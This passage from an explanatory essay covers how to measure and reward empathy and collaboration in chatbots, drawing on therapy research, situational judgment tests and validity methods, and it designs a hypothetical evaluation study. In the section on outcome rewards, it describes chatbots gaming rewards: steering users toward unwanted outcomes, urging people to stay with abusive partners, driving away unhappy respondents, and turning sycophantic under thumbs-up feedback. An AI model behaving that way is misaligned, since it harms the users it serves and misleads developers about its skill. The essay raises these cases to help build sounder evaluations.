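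The leadership test needed far fewer teams, probably because the leader alone gathered the clues and gave the answer. A leader one standard deviation above average improved the result by about 0.65 standard deviations, which corresponds to 42 percent of the variation, so six teams were enough for a reliability of about 0.8. One conversation with a chatbot has much less influence on what happens to the woman who lost the promotion, because her manager, savings, friends and next job offer will probably all matter more.

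### Does a therapist's empathy help the client?

The closest evidence on empathy comes from psychotherapy, where the result is whether the client gets better. In 2018 Robert Elliott and three co-authors pooled 82 studies of just over 6,000 clients and found a correlation of about 0.28 between ratings of a therapist's empathy and the client's results. Empathy accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in results, according to Mad in America, a website that reports on mental-health research.

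Clients' own ratings of empathy predicted results better than ratings by observers or therapists. An earlier meta-analysis by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found an overall correlation of 0.31 between empathy and results, and both clients' and observers' ratings predicted results better than therapists' ratings did.

These findings favour asking the recipient, but they don't prove that empathy caused the improvement. Clients who are getting better may see their therapist as more understanding. When the same client reports both the empathy and the result, a generally hopeful outlook can raise both scores. Some clients may also be easier to empathise with, and Elliott and colleagues suggest that empathy may depend at least as much on the client as on the therapist.

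In a later meta-analysis, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) examined a specific act instead of an overall rating. They pooled 43 samples from studies of empathic reflections, in which a therapist puts a client's experience back into words, for example by saying "That must hurt." Whether a therapist used reflections had virtually no relation to effectiveness within sessions, after them or at the end of treatment. They conclude that effectiveness depends on the timing, the delivery and how the therapist adjusts when the client confirms or corrects the reflection.

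Therapists may use more reflections when a client is struggling, which would hide any benefit. Even so, the finding doesn't support a rubric that awards a point for every reflection. Raters can agree that a therapist used a reflection, but only the client's later progress can show whether it helped.

### Why results are attractive as a reward

Noise in results is a less serious problem than bias in ratings if there are enough results. If a developer compared many versions of a chatbot using strangers' ratings with as much shared bias as in the earlier example, even the average of unlimited raters would have a correlation of only 0.76 with skill.

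Suppose the developer assigns people to the versions at random and measures how each person is doing a month later. The chatbot's skill accounts for only 2 percent of the variation, and everything else in people's lives accounts for the rest. One person's result is nearly useless as a measure of skill, with a correlation of only 0.14. But because the assignment is random, those other influences don't systematically favour one version, so averaging over more people reduces their effect. The average over 66 people per version measures skill as well as unlimited raters could at best, and the average over 1,000 people per version has a correlation of 0.98 with skill.

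The 2 percent is invented, and the real figure for a single conversation could be much smaller. At 0.1 percent, matching the raters would take about 1,330 people per version. A popular chatbot has enough users for that, so the number of people may not be the main obstacle for a large company.

### What stands in the way

Training requires knowing which reply was better, and results in the world can rarely show this. GRPO needs a reward for each of several replies to the same message, but a real user receives only one, and nobody can observe how they would have fared after another. Simulated users, as in CollabLLM and RLVER, make the comparison possible, but the results are then partly or wholly a model's predictions.

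A developer could instead train a reward model to predict people's later results from their conversations. This would replace raters' opinions with a signal closer to what matters. But training against it could still produce replies that it wrongly predicts will help, so the developer would have to keep checking its predictions against new results, waiting another month each time.

The delay and cost also make it hard for developers to compare versions that differ only slightly. A standard two-group trial needs about 1,600 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations. Following that many people requires money and their consent, and some of them will be in distress. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

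Results can also improve for the wrong reasons. If the reward depended on whether the woman was promoted within a year, a chatbot could do well by steering her towards an easier job she doesn't want. If it depended on whether couples stayed together, the chatbot could urge people to remain with partners who mistreat them. A reward for a finished document has a similar flaw, because the chatbot may produce the best document by writing everything itself instead of collaborating. If the result comes from a follow-up survey, the chatbot could raise its average by driving away the people who are doing badly, so they never answer.

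The chosen result can also leave out harms. The team-player experiments scored the problems a team solved, not whether anyone would want to work with that teammate again. A chatbot might help the woman win an appeal against the decision by encouraging her to belittle the colleague she trained. Her result would look excellent, but the colleague would not be in the data because they never used the chatbot.

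### What a reward built on results would need

The developer would first have to assign people to chatbots at random, because people who choose a gentle chatbot may already differ from those who choose a blunt one. The developer would also have to decide in advance which results to measure, and include some that bad advice would worsen. For the woman, these might be whether she regrets what she did, how she gets on with her colleague, and whether she still talks to her friends about her troubles or only to the chatbot. The developer should measure these results late enough for the consequences to appear, and track down people who stop responding.

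For collaboration, the reward should also subtract what the model could have achieved alone, as Weidmann and Deming do for people. Otherwise training may just make the model better at the task. Another solution is to use hidden-profile problems, which no member can solve without the others.

The woman's satisfaction when she closes the chat meets few of these requirements. It is a rating by the recipient, made before she knows what the reply will lead to. If the chatbot cheers on her resignation email, she may be delighted that night and regret it by Friday. Cheng's participants preferred the replies that left them less willing to make amends, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The therapy clients whose ratings predicted their results had an average of 25 sessions to learn whether the therapist understood them, while a thumbs-up may follow a single reply.

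Immediate satisfaction has some value as a measure of comfort, since feeling understood is part of what empathy is for. A developer could rely on it more if randomised trials showed that it predicted how people were doing later. The developer would need to recheck that link regularly, because a model trained to satisfy people could learn to do so in ways that don't help them.

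## How can one test whether a trained model has the skill?

The quickest way to test a trained model is to give it an exam written for people, and language models do very well on these. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the tests' original validation studies. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and you choose among five responses, from putting him off to cancelling the meeting. The correct answers come from experts or psychological theory.

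The models probably hadn't just memorised the answers. They outscored people by 30 points on a test of regulating one's own emotions, whose items are under copyright, and by 18 to 26 points on three tests whose items are available online. The models evidently know a good deal about emotions. But someone comforting a colleague has no list of five options to choose from, and may only discover what the colleague needs while talking to him.

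Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, tested nine models from 2025 on both kinds of task. The models answered questions with an expert key, such as which emotion a remark conceals, and wrote replies to people in distress, which an AI judge compared. GPT-5 came second on the keyed questions in both English and Chinese, but eighth and ninth on the replies. Kimi-k2 came sixth and seventh on the questions, but first and second on the replies. The rank correlation between the two tasks works out at about −0.3 in each language, although nine models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

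Knowing about emotions and responding to them may be separate abilities, but the way the judge scored replies could also explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the replies and was also one of the nine models. The researchers had chosen it partly because it penalised correct but formulaic replies. The answer key is also disputable. In one question, the groom misbehaved at his bachelor party, and the bride asks the best man whether he noticed anything. The keyed answer is to advise postponing the wedding if she has serious doubts, but a sensible friend might tell her to ask the groom.

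### What a good answer predicts in people

All five of Schlegel's tests are situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask what to do or what someone feels. Employers and medical schools use these tests to select people, so there is plenty of evidence about what the scores predict. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* cites average correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 with outcomes such as job performance, interpersonal skills and leadership.

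*Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026) pooled 27 studies of tests in which applicants write or speak their own answers. The overall correlation with later measures of interpersonal and professional skill was 0.22. It was 0.32 when the outcome closely matched what the test was meant to measure, and 0.17 otherwise. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in the outcome. Of the 100 pooled results, 41 concerned other selection procedures and only 17 concerned evaluations at work, so much of the evidence compares one assessment of applicants with another.

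Some people can also find the right answer without considering the situation. In *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues removed the situations from several tests and left only the possible responses. For 43 to 71 percent of the items, this made no significant difference to people's scores. Some differences may have been too small to detect, but high scorers also said they relied on general rules about which responses tend to work.

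A language model can learn such rules from text, so a developer could give it the same test with the situations removed and discard any item it still gets right. The remaining items would test whether the model reads the situation, but not whether it acts on that reading in conversation. People who choose better answers tend to behave somewhat better, but this may not hold for a model whose training rewarded a particular way of replying.

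### Is it the skill or the method?

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring a model from measuring an ability. Any test can produce a score, but the score measures an ability only if differences in that ability cause differences in the score. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes a way to check this by measuring several traits with several methods and examining all the correlations.

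Suppose a developer tests 60 chatbots on empathy, collaboration and judgment. An AI judge rates each skill from transcripts. The developer also measures each skill through the people who used the chatbots, by asking whether they felt understood, whether they solved a shared problem, and whether they later regretted a decision. These invented correlations show the pattern one would hope for, with reliabilities in brackets:

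| | Judge: empathy | Judge: collaboration | Judge: judgment | People: empathy | People: collaboration | People: judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: empathy** | (0.90) | | | | | |
| **Judge: collaboration** | 0.40 | (0.90) | | | | |
| **Judge: judgment** | 0.35 | 0.38 | (0.88) | | | |
| **People: empathy** | **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| **People: collaboration** | 0.24 | **0.58** | 0.22 | 0.34 | (0.82) | |
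| **People: judgment** | 0.18 | 0.23 | **0.55** | 0.30 | 0.32 | (0.78) |

The figures in bold compare two measures of the same skill. Campbell and Fiske have four requirements:

- The bold figures should be well above zero.
- They should be higher than the correlations between different skills measured by different methods, which are at most 0.25 here.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different skills measured by the same method, which are at most 0.40.
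- The skills should be related in the same way whichever method is used. Here empathy and collaboration are always the closest pair, and empathy and judgment the most distant.

If the judge's three ratings instead correlated at 0.80 with each other and at 0.15 with the matching results from people, they would mostly reflect the judge's general impression. Campbell and Fiske found many real cases like this. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test of the same qualities. The ratings of different qualities correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same quality correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word-association test was unreliable, but correcting for measurement error raises these same-quality correlations to only 0.18 to 0.28.

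A test can also fail by measuring something more general than the intended skill. Three parts of an early social intelligence test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a general mental ability test. A chatbot's empathy score might reflect how well it writes, so the matrix should include a quality such as fluency.

The methods also have to be substantially different. An AI judge and a human rater both read the transcript as outsiders, so they may agree because they share a bias. The matrix also needs many test-takers. With nine chatbots, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, while with 60 it runs from 0.28 to 0.67. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds formal significance tests and a correction for measurement error, which the original method lacked.

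#### The warning from assessment centres

At an assessment centre, an employer watches candidates perform several exercises, such as a group discussion and a role-play with an unhappy customer. Assessors rate the same skills in each exercise. If the ratings measured stable skills, a candidate's ratings for sensitivity should be similar in the discussion and the role-play. In 1982 Paul Sackett and George Dreher examined data from three organisations and found that ratings of different skills in one exercise had more in common than ratings of the same skill in different exercises. Later researchers have often found the same.

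Halo within each exercise could produce this pattern, but so could real differences in behaviour, since someone may be patient with a customer and overbearing in a group. Marsh and colleagues point out more generally that apparent method effects can carry real information. A chatbot might likewise comfort the bereaved well and people with trouble at work badly. A single average score would hide this difference, and a test with few scenarios might miss it.

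### A study of one trained model

Suppose a developer wants to know what a chatbot learned from training on empathy ratings. The following study compares the trained chatbot with the same model before that training and with a "template" chatbot. The template chatbot is that earlier model, instructed to paraphrase, validate and then advise in every conversation. The sample sizes and results are invented.

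| Part of the study | Size |
|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios, each played with all three chatbots | 120 |
| New human raters, who each score every scripted conversation | 4 |
| AI judges from companies whose models played no part in training | 2 |
| Pairs of prepared replies | 120 |
| Recipients with a problem of their own, assigned at random to the trained or untrained chatbot | 1,060 |
| Follow-up | After one month |

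Each scenario comes from a different person who has lived through something like it and can say what they needed at each point. An actor types that person's side of the conversation, as trained actors play patients in medical examinations. The developer shouldn't reuse a simulated person from training, because the chatbot may have learned to please that one. In 40 scenarios, the person is about to do something rash, such as sending a furious resignation email. A chatbot that encourages this gets the lowest score for the conversation, however warm it was.

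The template chatbot helps the developer choose scenarios. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, study exams in which people may use an AI, and ask how often someone could pass a question with the strongest cheap strategy. If that strategy succeeds with probability *c* and the test-taker with probability *P*, the question's information about the test-taker's skill shrinks by a factor of

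$$1 - \frac{c}{P}$$

If the template chatbot handles a scenario well 60 percent of the time and the trained one does so 80 percent of the time, the scenario is only a quarter as informative (1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25) as it would be if the template always failed. The developer should then look for a harder scenario.

#### More raters or more scenarios?

Generalisability theory, which Peh and colleagues also describe, splits the error in a score into its sources so that a developer can see which one to reduce. When every rater scores every chatbot on the same scenarios, the reliability of the comparison between chatbots is

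$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_s n_r}}$$

Here *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of scenarios and *n<sub>r</sub>* the number of raters. The four variances are:

- σ²<sub>m</sub>: real differences between chatbots in average quality.
- σ²<sub>ms</sub>: differences in which scenarios suit which chatbot.
- σ²<sub>mr</sub>: individual raters' fondness for a particular chatbot's style.
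- σ²<sub>e</sub>: everything else, including random error.

The developer estimates these in a pilot, for example with ten chatbots, 30 scenarios and five raters, or 1,500 ratings. Suppose the variances are 0.10, 0.40, 0.02 and 0.80. A decision study then puts different numbers of scenarios and raters into the formula:

| Scenarios | Raters | Ratings per chatbot | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.71 |
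| 20 | 6 | 120 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 3 | 240 | 0.87 |
| 120 | 4 | 480 | 0.91 |

Doubling the scenarios raises reliability more than doubling the raters, and 40 scenarios with three raters give slightly higher reliability than 20 scenarios with 12 raters, with half the ratings. Peh and colleagues report that people's performance also varies greatly from task to task, so the pilot is likely to show this pattern. But it could show the opposite. If the second variance were 0.05 and the third 0.20, doubling the scenarios from 20 to 40 would raise reliability only from 0.55 to 0.57, while doubling the raters from three to six would raise it to 0.70.

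A chatbot may also answer the same message differently each time. Adding new scenarios averages out this randomness too, so it is usually a better use of money than repeating old ones.

With 120 scenarios and four raters, the difference between two chatbots' average scores has a standard error of 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so a gap of less than about 0.3 points could be chance. A larger gap shows that raters of this kind prefer one chatbot, but these raters may share a bias with the raters whose judgments trained it, a problem that the other parts of the study address.

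#### Warm but mistaken, plain but apt

Suppose the woman who lost the promotion writes, "I've had enough sympathy. What do I say to my manager on Monday?" The developer prepares four replies of similar length:

| | Fits what she needs | Mistakes what she needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "That must hurt. On Monday, start by asking what decided it." | "That must hurt, after all you did for him. How are you tonight?" |
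| **Plain** | "Ask what decided it, then what would put you first next time." | "These things happen. There will probably be other promotions next year." |

The important comparison is between the plain reply that fits the scenario and the warm reply that doesn't. The person who supplied the scenario confirms which one fits. The developer then calculates how likely the chatbot is to write each reply, before and after training. This reflects the chatbot's behavior more closely than asking it to pick the better reply, which would be another situational judgment test.

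Suppose the untrained chatbot favours the plain, apt reply in 66 of the 120 pairs. If the trained one favours it in 90, training has made the chatbot more sensitive to what people need. If it favours it in only 42, training has taught the chatbot to prefer warm replies even when they don't meet the person's need. If the chatbot's preference changes in 40 pairs, a net shift of more than 12 is unlikely to be chance. Running the same pairs through the reward model would show whether the preference came from that model.

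#### When the person's needs change

In 60 of the 120 scenarios, the person needs something different from the fourth message on. Thirty of these people first want comfort and then a plan, and 30 do the reverse. Some announce the change and others only hint at it. In the other 60 scenarios, the person wants the same thing throughout, which is comfort in 30 and a plan in 30.

The people who supplied the scenarios read the conversations without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and mark whether it changed its approach. If it adapts in 48 of the 60 conversations where needs change (80%) and switches needlessly in nine of the other 60 (15%), it scores 80 − 15 = 65 points. A chatbot that always moves from comfort to advice at the fourth message would adapt correctly in 30 conversations of the first group, switch needlessly in 30 of the second, and score zero. If needs had always changed from comfort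 to advice, this habit would have looked like skill.

#### What happens to the recipients

The 1,060 recipients each discuss a real problem, and the study excludes anyone in crisis. They rate the conversation when it ends. A month later they report how the problem turned out, whether they regret what they did, and how they get on with the other people involved. If a quarter of the recipients drop out, just under 400 remain in each group, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The developer should also check whether more people dropped out of one group than the other.

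These conversations can also be used to build a multitrait-multimethod matrix that compares conversations instead of chatbots. The new raters score a random 200 of them for listening, fit to the person's needs and soundness of advice, and the recipients answer the same questions. If the raters' three scores correlate much more strongly with each other than with the recipients' matching scores, the developer should not interpret the raters' scores as measures of three separate skills.

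### How to read the results

The developer should decide what would count as evidence before collecting any:

| | Suggests skill | Suggests exploitation | Leaves the matter undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New raters and AI judges** | Trained chatbot beats both the untrained and the template chatbot | Training reward rose, but these scores did not | Trained chatbot beats the untrained one but not the template |
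| **Paired replies** | Shift towards plain but apt | Shift towards warm but mistaken | Shift small enough to be chance |
| **Changed needs** | Adapts more often without more needless switches | Follows the same sequence whatever the person needs | No clear difference from the untrained chatbot |
| **Recipients** | Better off after a month | More satisfied at first, but worse off after a month | More satisfied at first, with no detectable difference later |

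The first row is the weakest evidence of skill, because shared rater bias could explain it. The case for skill would be strong if the trained chatbot also did better on the paired replies and the changed needs, and its recipients were better off a month later. If the later results showed no difference, the first three rows could still show that the chatbot had got better at recognising and responding to needs, but not that this helped anyone. One conversation may well have an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, which this study would probably miss.

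The results may also be mixed. Suppose the trained chatbot adapts better to changed needs but encourages more of the 40 people who are about to do something rash. The developer could fairly claim that the chatbot had become more responsive, but its judgment would have got worse, and an average over all 120 scenarios might hide the decline.

The test will also lose its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions of the chatbot. Each choice favours versions that happen to suit these scenarios and raters, much as training favours replies that suit the reward model. The developer should therefore hold back a second set of scenarios until the final version is ready, and recruit different raters to score its replies.
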